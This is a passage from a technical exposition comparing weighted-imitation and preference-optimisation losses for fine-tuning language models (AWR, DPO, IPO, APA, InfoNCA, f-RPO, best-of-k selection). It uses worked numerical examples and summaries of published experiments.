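| Data, μ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Starting model, π_ref | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| AWR target | 0.098 | 0.201 | 0.454 | 0.247 | 1.85 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.203 | 0.737 | 2.67 |

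AWR would make this model worse, as linear weights would.

Multiplying each weight by π_ref(y)/μ(y) corrects this exactly, because it replaces μ with π_ref and so makes the target the RLHF optimum. This requires knowing μ(y), which nobody can calculate for human writers and which developers of closed models often don't disclose. Even when μ(y) is available, the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If π_ref gives each token 5 percent more probability than μ does, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 17,000. In the example, where the ratios range only from 0.25 to 8, the correction reduces the effective sample size from 45 percent of the dataset to 9 percent.

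*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) studies a more general method, distributional policy gradients (DPG), that helps explain why AWR does not need μ(y). In DPG, developers specify a target distribution with an unnormalized function P(y), then minimize the forward KL from the target to the policy. Each sample drawn from a distribution q gets the weight P(y)/q(y). In the versions the paper describes, q is the current policy or an earlier one, so its probabilities are easy to compute. AWR corresponds to the case where q is μ and P(y) is μ(y)·exp(A(y)/β), so the unknown μ(y) cancels and the weight is exp(A(y)/β). If the target had any other base, μ(y) would not cancel.

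Some derivations avoid the ratio by assuming that π_ref generated the data. For instance, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *RLHF in an SFT Way* but train on an existing preference dataset. Using π_ref as the base also limits the target, because tilting can't give probability to a response that has none under π_ref. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan write that OAPL, a recent method whose target tilts a frozen reference policy, can only preserve or reweight behaviours already present in that policy.

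### Forward KL and the RLHF objective

Even when μ and π_ref are the same, AWR and RLHF are guaranteed to reach the same policy only if the model can represent the target. Otherwise, RLHF approaches the policy closest to the target in reverse KL, and AWR approaches the closest in forward KL.

Suppose the model in the example must give A and C the same probability. Forward KL preserves their combined share of the target, so A and C each get 0.276, while B and D keep their target shares of 0.201 and 0.247. This makes A nearly three times as likely as it is under the target, and the average reward is 1.49. Reverse KL penalizes that excess more heavily, so it lowers A and C to 0.243 each and raises B to 0.230 and D to 0.284, for an average reward of 1.57. The RLHF objective, which also penalizes distance from μ, is 1.25 for the forward KL policy and 1.26 for the reverse KL policy, so the choice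 of direction makes little difference here.

AWR's derivation uses both directions of the KL divergence. The constraint limits KL(π‖μ), but the projection minimizes KL(π*‖π). If the model can't represent π*, the trained policy is generally not the best solution to the original constrained problem.

Forward KL is the practical choice because it requires only samples from the data. Nair and colleagues explain that reverse KL requires the probability of each action under the data distribution, which developers would have to estimate with another model. In a simulated running task, the researchers found that such models became less accurate as new data arrived during training.

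Korbak and colleagues show that matching a target P is different from maximizing a reward, even when the gradients look alike. With samples from the current policy π, the DPG gradient has the form of a policy gradient with P(y)/π(y) as the reward. But the average of this reward is Σ_y P(y), which is the same for every policy, so training can't be maximizing it. Training instead changes how closely the policy's probabilities match the target's. Matching can also express goals for a whole distribution, such as having half of a model's outputs mention women, which no reward for individual outputs can specify.

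### Baselines and the weight of each prompt

The baseline cancels within a prompt, so raw rewards and advantages produce the same target, but the baseline does affect how much each prompt counts in the loss. Projecting onto each prompt's target separately would require dividing the weights by that prompt's Z. The last line of Peng and colleagues' derivation omits this division, so the loss counts each prompt in proportion to its Z. This is equivalent to tilting the joint distribution of prompts and responses, which makes prompts with large average weights more common.

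Even with advantages, prompts with widely spread rewards get more weight. Z is 1 if all responses to a prompt have the same reward, and more than 1 otherwise. It is 1.57 in the example and would be 5.45 if every reward were twice as large.

The baseline that makes every prompt count equally is β log E_μ[exp(r(y)/β)], which is 1.40 in the example, compared with an average reward of 0.95. Developers can approximate its effect by dividing each weight by the average weight of the stored responses to the same prompt. This needs several responses per prompt. With only one, each weight is divided by itself, and the method reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues consider Z hard to evaluate from a fixed dataset and describe subtracting the average value as an approximate normalization.

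When Peng and colleagues removed the baseline from AWR, performance fell noticeably. Since the baseline makes no difference to an exact fit, the drop must come from limited capacity, optimization, or their cap on large weights. A cap prevents the baseline from cancelling. With a cap of 5 and β = 1, raw rewards would give C and D the same weight, because exp(2) and exp(3) both exceed the cap. With advantages, only D would reach the cap, so C would get a smaller weight than D.

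Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the weight, not from the reward inside the exponential. This doesn't bias the gradient when the samples come from the current policy, because the average of ∇log π(y) over those samples is zero. Korbak and colleagues show that for samples from another distribution q, the baseline must also include the ratio π(y)/q(y). This is why adding a constant to linear weights changes the result on fixed data.

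### Advantage-induced policy alignment

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) criticize AWR for missing RLHF's target policy. They consider online training, where the model generates new responses in each round. AWR then tilts the previous round's policy instead of π_ref, so its target changes each round. If the fits are exact and the rewards stay the same, two rounds at β = 1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.5, and more rounds move the policy further from the starting model.

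Their alternative, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), replaces forward KL with a squared error:

E_μ[(log π(y) − A(y)/β − log π_ref(y))²].

The base distribution is now π_ref, regardless of who wrote the responses. The data distribution affects only how much each response's error counts. APA can also directly lower a response's probability when the model gives it more than its target probability, whereas in weighted imitation a stored response's probability can fall only because others rise.

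Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss is smallest when π matches the RLHF target on every response that the data can contain, if the model can represent the target. However, they set Z to 1 in both the loss and the proof, arguing that Z is close to 1 when A(y)/β is small. The AWR weights are then also close to 1, so they hardly distinguish between good and bad responses.

For a single prompt, setting Z to 1 only rescales AWR's loss and leaves its solution unchanged, but it changes the solution of the squared loss. If μ is the reference policy in the example and β = 1, the true Z is 1.57, so no policy can bring the squared loss to zero with Z set to 1. The policy that minimizes it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.141, 0.252, 0.444 and 0.163, for an average reward of 1.63 instead of 1.85.

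In online experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, APA reached a higher reward than AWR and PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, at each of three model sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from Stack Exchange, AWR was somewhat unstable at every setting tried. The temperature β may explain part of the difference. The experiments used β = 0.1 for APA but β = 1 for AWR, because AWR's loss exploded at 0.1. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of about 22,000 in AWR but adds 10 inside APA's square. The comparisons with AWR also relied on the reward model used in training, since the separate evaluation by GPT-4 did not include AWR.

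On fixed data the order was reversed, and AWR did better than APA. Zhu and colleagues scored all the responses in the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with a reward model and trained models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters on them. AWR also did better than implicit language Q-learning, another method for fixed data, but none of the methods added much to supervised fine-tuning. APA performed poorly, and they concluded that it "cannot be directly adapted" to this setting. They suggest that APA learns only about responses in the data, with no guarantee that it will behave well on the responses the trained model produces.

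They also write that AWR would reach the RLHF target with unlimited fixed data. By their formula for AWR's solution, this is true only when π_ref produced the data.

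## What DPO-style losses fit, and the case for pushing bad responses down

Weighted imitation pulls the policy towards whatever produced the data, and it lowers the probability of a bad response only by raising the probability of others. DPO uses the reference policy as its base and directly lowers the probability of rejected responses.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Solving the formula for the tilted target π* for the reward gives

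r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z cancels in the difference between two rewards, so under Bradley–Terry the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l is

P(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, then choose the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. They call r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the implicit reward. With y_w as the preferred response and y_l as the rejected one, the loss is

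L(π) = −E[log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l))].

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, except that the score comes from the language model's own probabilities. An update moves the parameters in the direction

β·E[σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w))·(∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))].

The term ∇log π(y_w) is ordinary imitation of the preferred response, and −∇log π(y_l) pushes the rejected response down. The factor multiplying both terms is large when the implicit reward orders the pair wrongly. It is 0.95 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 3, and 0.05 if it is lower by 3. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a factor of 0.5, even if the model produces the rejected response far more often. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this factor.

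### The minimizer does not depend on who wrote the data

Suppose that judges' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the data contain unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses. The loss for a pair is smallest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one, which happens when the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in true reward. Only the RLHF optimum, π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, satisfies this for all pairs. The behaviour distribution μ affects how often each pair appears, and so how much weight errors on it get in the loss, but it doesn't change the minimizer, because that policy predicts the preference probability correctly for every pair.

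Weighted imitation has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, where the starting model was better than the data, AWR lowered the average reward from 2.00 to 1.85. DPO would instead raise it to 2.67 using responses from the same μ, and would not require μ(y).

Real judges' preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum, provided that RLHF uses the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward and that this reward is finite. But if no reward fits every pair, the best fit is a compromise weighted towards the pairs μ produces most often, so the result does depend on μ.

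### What the loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. The gap is 3 if log π(y_w) rises by 2 and log π(y_l) falls by 1, and it is also 3 if they fall by 5 and 8, respectively. In the second case, both responses lose probability to responses outside the pair.

A single small step on one pair can't lower the preferred response's probability if each response has its own adjustable parameter. Let π(y) be proportional to exp(s(y)), where each response has a separate logit s(y). The update raises s(y_w) and lowers s(y_l) by the same amount, so the preferred response always gains probability. In a language model the two responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed this in some of the models they trained for *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy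 Data*.

The loss constrains the policy even less when comparisons are missing. Suppose judges compare A, B and C but never see D, with β = 1 and π_ref equal to μ. The loss then fixes the proportions among A, B and C at 0.13 to 0.27 to 0.60, but not their total probability. A policy that gives D 90 percent of the probability has the same loss as one that gives it 5 percent, although under the first policy C, the best response the judges saw, would fall from 0.25 to 0.06. D is a good response in this example, but the loss would be the same if it were gibberish.

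### Pairs that always go one way

If every judge prefers D to A, no finite reward gap minimizes the logistic loss, so at any β the DPO loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that small samples produce unanimous pairs even when judges disagree. If 80 percent of judges prefer D, three judges drawn at random will all choose it about half the time, and in a dataset with one judgement per pair, every pair is unanimous.

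They tested this with three possible responses, a, b and c, a uniform reference policy, and one judgement per pair, where a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged to always giving a at every temperature they tried. They add that a response that never wins gets zero probability, and that such responses are common when there are many possible responses and the dataset is small. They think RLHF is less prone to this problem because regularization keeps the reward model from reaching the infinite rewards needed to fit pairs in which one response always wins.

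Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats a response from μ, with the same KL penalty as RLHF. This probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty the way an unbounded implicit reward can, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also explains. On fixed data the objective becomes a squared loss:

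E[(log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β))²].

IPO gives the gap a finite target, 1/(2β). Once the gap exceeds this target, the gradient changes sign and shrinks it. With two responses, a uniform reference and unanimous judges, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

IPO's optimum depends on μ, unlike DPO's. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this optimum as π_ref multiplied by exp(win rate/β) and renormalized, where the win rate is measured against μ. In the running example, the win rates of A, B, C and D are 0.31, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.85, a much narrower range than the rewards, so IPO selects much more weakly at the same β. At β = 1, IPO raises the average reward only from 0.95 to 1.12, while DPO raises it to 1.85.

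The finite margin can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the margin must be large enough to overcome the reference policy's preference for the rejected response. With π_ref equal to μ, A starts eight times as likely as D. If the data held only the pair D ≻ A, a perfect IPO fit at β = 1 would still leave A nearly five times as likely as D, and D would become more likely than A only if β were below 0.24.

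IPO shares DPO's weakness when comparisons are missing. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimizer when μ and π_ref can produce the same responses, and show that it has infinitely many when the data omit a response that π_ref can produce.

### Does imitation move probability too slowly?

The theoretical argument for pushing down bad responses concerns speed. Tajwar and colleagues assign each response its own logit and compare one gradient step towards a target q. Apart from a constant shared by all responses, a step with learning rate η changes the log-probability of y by

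- forward KL: η·(q(y) − π(y))
- reverse KL: η·π(y)·[log(q(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖q)]

The difference matters because training usually stops before either method reaches q. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reverse KL moves probability more aggressively than forward KL. If two responses are equally likely but have different target probabilities, reverse KL separates them faster. If two responses have the same high target, it raises the more likely one more, and if both are well above their targets, it lowers the more likely one more. They call this mode-seeking, even though the model can represent the whole target distribution.

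Whether reverse KL or forward KL separates two responses faster depends on the responses' current probabilities, because the reverse-KL step contains the factor π(y). Take two responses whose target probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10. If both currently have a probability of 0.40, reverse KL separates them at a rate of 0.44 and forward KL at 0.20. If both currently have a probability of 0.05, the rates are 0.05 for reverse KL and 0.20 for forward KL.

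Both effects appear in the running example. The table gives the first change to each logit at a learning rate of 1, with π_ref = μ and β = 1:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, as in weighted imitation | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reverse KL | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| DPO | −0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Reverse KL lowers the probability of A, the common bad response, more than forward KL does, but raises the probability of D, the rare best response, only half as fast. Its first step still raises the average reward about 20 percent faster, because at this stage making a common bad response less likely helps more than making a rare good one more likely.

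DPO's steps are smaller but follow almost the same pattern as those of reverse KL, though Tajwar and colleagues do not claim that DPO minimizes reverse KL. They prove that, for suitable data, a push-down term widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses at least as fast as imitation alone. The preferred response also gains more probability, as long as the gradients of the two log-probabilities do not point in similar directions. Two nearly identical texts are likely to violate that condition.

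In the experiments, pushing bad responses down helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. The one-step formulas can't fully explain this, because they favour reverse KL on responses that are already likely.

### Contrasting several scored responses

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO minimizes forward KL to the tilted target, so a model that cannot represent the target will spread its probability over all of the target's modes and the poor responses between them. They argue that RLHF, which minimizes reverse KL, would instead concentrate probability on the main modes.

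Their alternative, efficient exact optimization (EXO), takes K responses sampled from the starting model and forms two distributions over them. In the simplest form of EXO, the policy distribution p_π(i) is proportional to π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i), and the reward distribution p_r(i) is proportional to exp(r(y_i)/β). EXO minimizes KL(p_π‖p_r). Ji and colleagues prove that this asymptotically moves the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning, regardless of which policies the model can represent. The responses can be collected in advance, but unlike in DPO, they must come from the starting model.

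*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) derives InfoNCA, a loss that compares the same two distributions in the opposite direction. In the derivation, one response is drawn from the tilted target and mixed with K − 1 responses from μ, the target's base distribution. Given all K responses, the probability that response i came from the target is p_r(i). Training fits p_π to these probabilities by cross-entropy, which amounts to minimizing KL(p_r‖p_π).

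With two responses and Bradley–Terry judges, InfoNCA at β = 1 has the same expected loss as DPO, so its first step matches the DPO row of the table. As the number of responses K grows, its first step approaches the forward-KL row. Ji and colleagues' description therefore fits the loss better when the loss contrasts many responses at once than when it contrasts two. They also study where training ends for a model that can't fit the target, whereas Tajwar and colleagues study how fast a model that can fit the target reaches it.

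Expanding the InfoNCA loss shows how close it is to weighted imitation. Up to a constant, it equals

−Σ_i p_r(i) log π(y_i) + log Σ_j π(y_j)/π_ref(y_j).

The sum on the left is weighted imitation, with exponential weights that add up to 1 for each prompt. The logarithm on the right pushes every response down in proportion to p_π. Together they raise a response when p_r exceeds p_π and lower it when p_r is smaller. If a prompt has one copy each of A, B, C and D, then at β = 1 their p_r values are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, while their p_π values all start at 0.25. The first step raises D, barely changes C and lowers A and B. Because the scores are finite, the loss stops pushing responses apart at a finite gap, which ordinary DPO can't guarantee for one-way pairs.

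### Negative weights have no floor

Weighted imitation can push bad responses down more directly by giving them negative weights, for example by using advantages as linear weights. But the loss term −w(y) log π(y) then falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Response A has an advantage of −0.95, so every tenfold cut in its probability lowers its part of the loss by another 2.2, before multiplying by its share of the data. The loss therefore has no minimum, and driving A's probability close enough to zero can outweigh any harm to the other responses.

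This argument is strong against raw negative weights but applies less to the contrastive losses. DPO's loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses grows. At a gap of 5, the factor that scales the gradient is below 0.01, although it never reaches zero on pairs whose preference label always goes the same way. IPO and InfoNCA have finite targets for the responses they compare.

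### Full rankings

For ranked lists, Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit reward into the Plackett–Luce model. The loss for a ranking y₁ ≻ … ≻ y_K is

−Σ_k log[exp(r̂(y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r̂(y_j))].

If judges' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and the data cover every response, the tilted π_ref again minimizes the loss. For the ranking D, C, B, A, the first update changes the implicit rewards in the proportions 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so the largest change lowers the reward of A, the worst response.

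*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, October 2026) introduces f-RPO, a method that uses rankings without a Plackett–Luce model. It treats each ranking as samples from two overlapping distributions, one of preferred responses and one of rejected ones. Training estimates an f-divergence between them, one of a family of measures of difference that includes both directions of KL.

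The response at rank i of k counts as preferred with weight proportional to k − i. Each lower-ranked response, at rank j, counts as rejected against it with weight proportional to j − i. For four responses ranked D, C, B, A from best to worst, the total weight as preferred is 0.50 for D, 0.33 for C, 0.17 for B and 0 for A. The total weight as rejected is 0 for D, 0.08 for C, 0.28 for B and 0.64 for A.

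Let R(y) be the density of y among the preferred responses divided by its density among the rejected ones. For the reverse-KL version, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·R(y)^(1/β). Haldar and colleagues prove that with these weights the implicit reward never ranks a worse response above a better one. The policy's own probabilities follow the ranking only if β is small enough for R(y)^(1/β) to outweigh any opposing differences in π_ref(y).

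R depends on how a response ranks against the rest of the data. With two responses per prompt, a response better than 90 percent of the data has R = 9, whether it is slightly or much better. The target therefore depends on μ, as IPO's does. The proof also assumes that the policy can produce the required implicit reward for each response separately, which is generally impossible because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. DPO avoids this problem by using only differences between implicit rewards.

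Using each implicit reward separately also lets a loss penalize a drop in both. For a pair, the reverse-KL loss is exp(−r̂(y_w)) + r̂(y_l). If both implicit rewards fall from 0 to −1, this loss rises from 1 to 1.72, whereas DPO's loss doesn't change. But the term r̂(y_l) puts a negative weight on log π(y_l), so if a response only ever comes last in the data, the loss can fall without bound. The total-variation version is bounded, but its optimum sends implicit rewards to plus or minus infinity, so β doesn't limit them.

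Haldar and colleagues tested f-RPO on 1,675 prompts with five responses each, ranked by a reward model. They kept only prompts with clear gaps between adjacent scores, and trained every method for one epoch at β = 0.1. The table gives the rank correlation between each trained model's average log-probability per token and the reward model's ranking on test prompts:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
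|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Switching DPO from pairs to whole lists added at most 0.014. The choice of divergence mattered more. On the smallest model, the forward-KL version of f-RPO scored 0.093, below ordinary DPO on pairs. On the 7B model, the total-variation version identified the best of the five responses 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.3 percent before training and 30.5 percent for Plackett–Luce DPO.

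The gains in generated text were larger. GPT-4.1 mini compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with the answers the model gave before training. Across four models, the total-variation version won between 55 and 95 percent of comparisons, and Plackett–Luce DPO won between 49 and 69 percent. All the methods used the same β and learning rate, which may not suit such differently shaped losses equally well, and the comparison did not include weighted imitation.

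## How temperature sets the strength of selection and the distance moved

Exponentially weighted imitation and DPO both have a temperature β. The same β gives both methods the same optimum if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited, and μ equals π_ref. Otherwise, β still determines the target of weighted imitation, but in DPO it may affect only how quickly the policy drifts.

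### Reward, distance and effective sample size

The target of exponential weighting is q(y) = μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so log(q(y)/μ(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z. Averaging this over q gives the distance of the target from the data:

KL(q‖μ) = E_q[r]/β − log Z.

In the example at β = 1, this is 1.85 − 1.40 = 0.45. Other temperatures give these targets:

| β | Share of D | Average reward | KL from μ | Effective sample size, % of data |
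|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.04 | 0.004 | 99 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.40 | 0.12 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.47 | 1.35 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 2.91 | 2.56 | 6 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5 |

As the temperature β falls, each further gain in average reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence. Differentiating both quantities with respect to 1/β shows that a small increase in KL raises the average reward by β times that increase. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.62 to the average reward and 0.90 to the KL, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 0.44 and 1.21.

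The effective sample size, as a share of the data, is (E_μ[w])²/E_μ[w²]. It can't exceed exp(−KL(q‖μ)), so a target q far from the data distribution μ depends on a small share of the examples, whatever weights produce it. At β = 0.5, a thousand stored responses carry about as much information as 150 equally weighted ones.

*Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) measured how such a collapse affects return in a different reinforcement learning problem, where the weights correct for how often a policy visits each situation. The experiment raised every weight to a power p, which for exponential weights is the same as changing the temperature from β to β/p. Over 100 training datasets, p = 0.2 gave a median effective sample size of 78 percent and a return 4.29 higher than unweighted training. Raising p to 0.5 increased the gain to 6.14, even though the median effective sample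 size fell to 54 percent. With the full weights (p = 1), the effective sample size was 1.4 percent and the return was 16.34 lower than without weights.

### The two limits

At high β, where training approaches plain imitation, the KL divergence is about Var_μ(r)/(2β²), so doubling β cuts the distance to roughly a quarter.

At low β the target contains only the best response in the data. In the example, its KL divergence from μ can't exceed log(1/0.05), or 3.0, and its average reward can't exceed 3, even if the model could write something better than D. For real text the limit on KL divergence is much higher. If μ gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.5, a model that has memorized the response and always produces it word for word has a KL divergence of 139 from μ.

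*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) weights each response by exp(A/β) divided by the sum of that term over the prompt's k responses. Each weight approaches 1/k as the temperature β rises, and the best response's weight approaches 1 as β falls toward 0.

Tuning the temperature doesn't remove the dependence on stored responses. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared AWR with a method that adjusts the policy's own action to raise its estimated value, while also imitating the data. They tuned both methods separately for each of 16 combinations of control task and value estimate, and AWR was clearly better in only one. On a simulated running task with one value estimate, AWR scored 78 and the other method scored 131. However, the other method follows the gradient of the estimated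 value with respect to a continuous action, which has no direct equivalent for text.

### Temperature in DPO

In DPO, when judges disagree at the rates Bradley–Terry predicts, halving β doubles the log-ratio gap that best fits each pair. But when one response always wins, the best-fitting gap is infinite at any β.

A short calculation shows what β does in that case. Take a single pair, give each response its own logit, and train by gradient descent in small steps. Let h be the increase in log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) since the start, and t the learning rate times the number of steps. Then h grows at the rate 2β·σ(−βh), which gives

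βh + exp(βh) − 1 = 2β²t.

At t = 10, h is 2.9 for β = 1 and 1.0 for β = 0.1. At t = 1,000, it is 7.6 for β = 1 and 29 for β = 0.1. A high β moves the policy further at first because it multiplies the gradient, but less later on because the gradient fades sooner. h keeps growing in both cases. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale gradients, largely remove the early difference.

Weighted imitation has a fixed target on the same data as long as the weights are finite. If the fitted reward also grows without bound, training copies the best response in the dataset, whereas DPO can move probability to responses outside it.

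Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit this kind of overfitting in DPO. IPO's finite target for the gap gives β a lasting effect. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO still doesn't keep either response's probability close to its value under π_ref.

### Imitating the best of k

Rankings can set the strength of selection without a temperature. Suppose developers draw k responses from μ for each prompt and train only on the best one. If there are no ties, and F(y) is the share of μ that scores lower than y, the target is

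q(y) = k·μ(y)·F(y)^(k−1).

Any of the k draws could be the winner, and the other k − 1 must all score lower.

For responses drawn from μ, u = F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the KL divergence doesn't depend on the rewards:

KL(q‖μ) = ∫₀¹ k·u^(k−1)·log(k·u^(k−1)) du = log k − (k−1)/k.

This divergence is 0.64 for k = 4 and 1.84 for k = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also derives the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(μ‖q) = k − 1 − log k, which is 1.6 for k = 4 and 12.2 for k = 16. The reverse divergence grows much faster because best-of-k selection almost eliminates the lowest-ranked responses. The same paper's formula for Rényi divergence, a generalization of KL, implies an effective sample size of (2k − 1)/k² of the data, or 44 percent for k = 4 and 12 percent for k = 16.

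*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL formula gives only an upper bound when responses can repeat, as they can in the example. The best of four draws is A with probability 0.03, B with 0.21, C with 0.57 and D with 0.19. The average reward is 1.92 and the KL divergence is 0.58. Exponential weights reach the same average reward at β = 0.92 with a slightly lower divergence of 0.52.

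Although best-of-k selection is slightly less efficient, it never makes a response more than k times as likely as it is in the data, so the KL divergence is always below log k. It is also unaffected by the scale of the rewards. If D's reward were 6 instead of 3, exponential weighting at β = 1 would raise D's share of the target from 0.25 to 0.87, while best-of-four selection would leave it at 0.19.

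### Bounded selection and uncertain rewards

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, use a more general version of this selection. Their method, FTW, repeatedly draws C stored responses at random, keeps the top K, and imitates those equally. It adapts the cross-entropy method, an optimization procedure from the 1990s that repeatedly refits a distribution to its best samples. With K = 1 the target is the best of C, and with K = C it is the whole dataset. No response gets more than C/K times the average weight.

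Their analysis concerns rewards that vary when the same response is scored again. Suppose a response's reward is normally distributed with mean m and variance s². Its average exponential weight is then exp(m/β + s²/(2β²)), the same as the weight of a response with a certain reward of

m + s²/(2β).

This certain reward, called the certainty equivalent, exceeds m by an amount that grows without limit as the variance rises and doubles when β is halved. Exponential weighting is therefore risk-seeking, and more so at low temperatures.

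Under rank-based selection the excess has a limit. If the stored rewards are normally distributed with mean m₀ and variance s₀², the certainty equivalent for choosing the better of two responses is

m₀ + (m − m₀)·s₀/√(s₀² + s²).

As the noise in a response's reward grows, its certainty equivalent under pairwise selection (K = 1, C = 2) moves towards the average response's reward, m₀. For example, let m₀ = 0 and s₀ = 1, and take a poor response whose reward has mean −1 and standard deviation 2. Exponential weighting at β = 1 treats it like a response with a guaranteed reward of +1, while pairwise selection treats it like one with a guaranteed reward of −0.45. For other values of K and C, the limit is a threshold that rises as selection becomes stricter. De Vries and colleagues find that DPO has the same certainty equivalent as pairwise selection, because both depend only on which response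 wins.

De Vries and colleagues tested the predictions on a choice between an option that paid 10 on average and a distractor that paid 0 on average with much higher variance. As the variance increased, the exponential version of FTW was the quickest to settle on the distractor. At high enough variance, DPO and rank-based FTW chose at random. DPO reached that point at lower variance than rank-based FTW, even when the theory gave both the same certainty equivalent. They attribute this to DPO's more aggressive updates, which their analysis of the final policy doesn't cover.

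They also used FTW to train language models on their own recent responses rather than on fixed data. On Search-R1, a question-answering task with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 35.5 percent accuracy with K = 1 and C = 4. Published results on this task were 32.5 percent for PPO and 33.6 percent for GRPO, an online method that compares responses sampled for the same prompt. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, FTW with C = 5 learned about as well as PPO and GRPO when K was 1 or 2, but collapsed when K was 3.

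Sokoban's rewards show only success or failure, and a group of five often contained fewer than three successes. FTW filled the rest of its top three with failures and imitated them, which made later successes rarer. Fixed data would prevent this feedback loop because the responses never change, but a rule that always keeps the top three would still imitate failures for any prompt with fewer than three good responses.

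### Clipping and standardization

Exponential weights can become so large that a few examples dominate training, so implementations usually cap them. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that Peng and colleagues capped AWR's weights at 20, and report that the same cap worked best for their own method.

A cap of 20 takes effect when the advantage exceeds β log 20, or about 3β. In the example, it changes nothing at β = 1. At β = 0.5, D's weight would be 60, and capping it at 20 lowers the target's average reward from 2.47 to 2.16, about the same as using β = 0.7 with no cap. Reducing β further lowers the average reward to 2.10 at β = 0.25 and toward 1.58 as β approaches zero, because every response with a positive advantage, however small, eventually gets a weight of 20. The highest average reward with this cap is 2.18, at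 β = 0.68, where D's weight just reaches the cap.

Another way to prevent extreme weights is to choose the largest acceptable weight and solve for the temperature. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) does this for the weights of individual tokens. It starts at a temperature of 1, doubles it until no weight exceeds the limit, then searches between the last two values. This preserves the exponential form of the weights, whereas a cap makes all the weights above it equal. In the example, applying this method to whole responses with a limit of about five times the average weight would give β = 1.

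Standardization also changes the temperature. If developers divide advantages by their standard deviation s before exponentiating, the weight becomes exp(A/(sβ)), so the temperature in the original reward units is sβ. In the example, s is 0.92, so a nominal β of 1 acts as a temperature of 0.92. Doubling every reward would double s and leave the weights unchanged.

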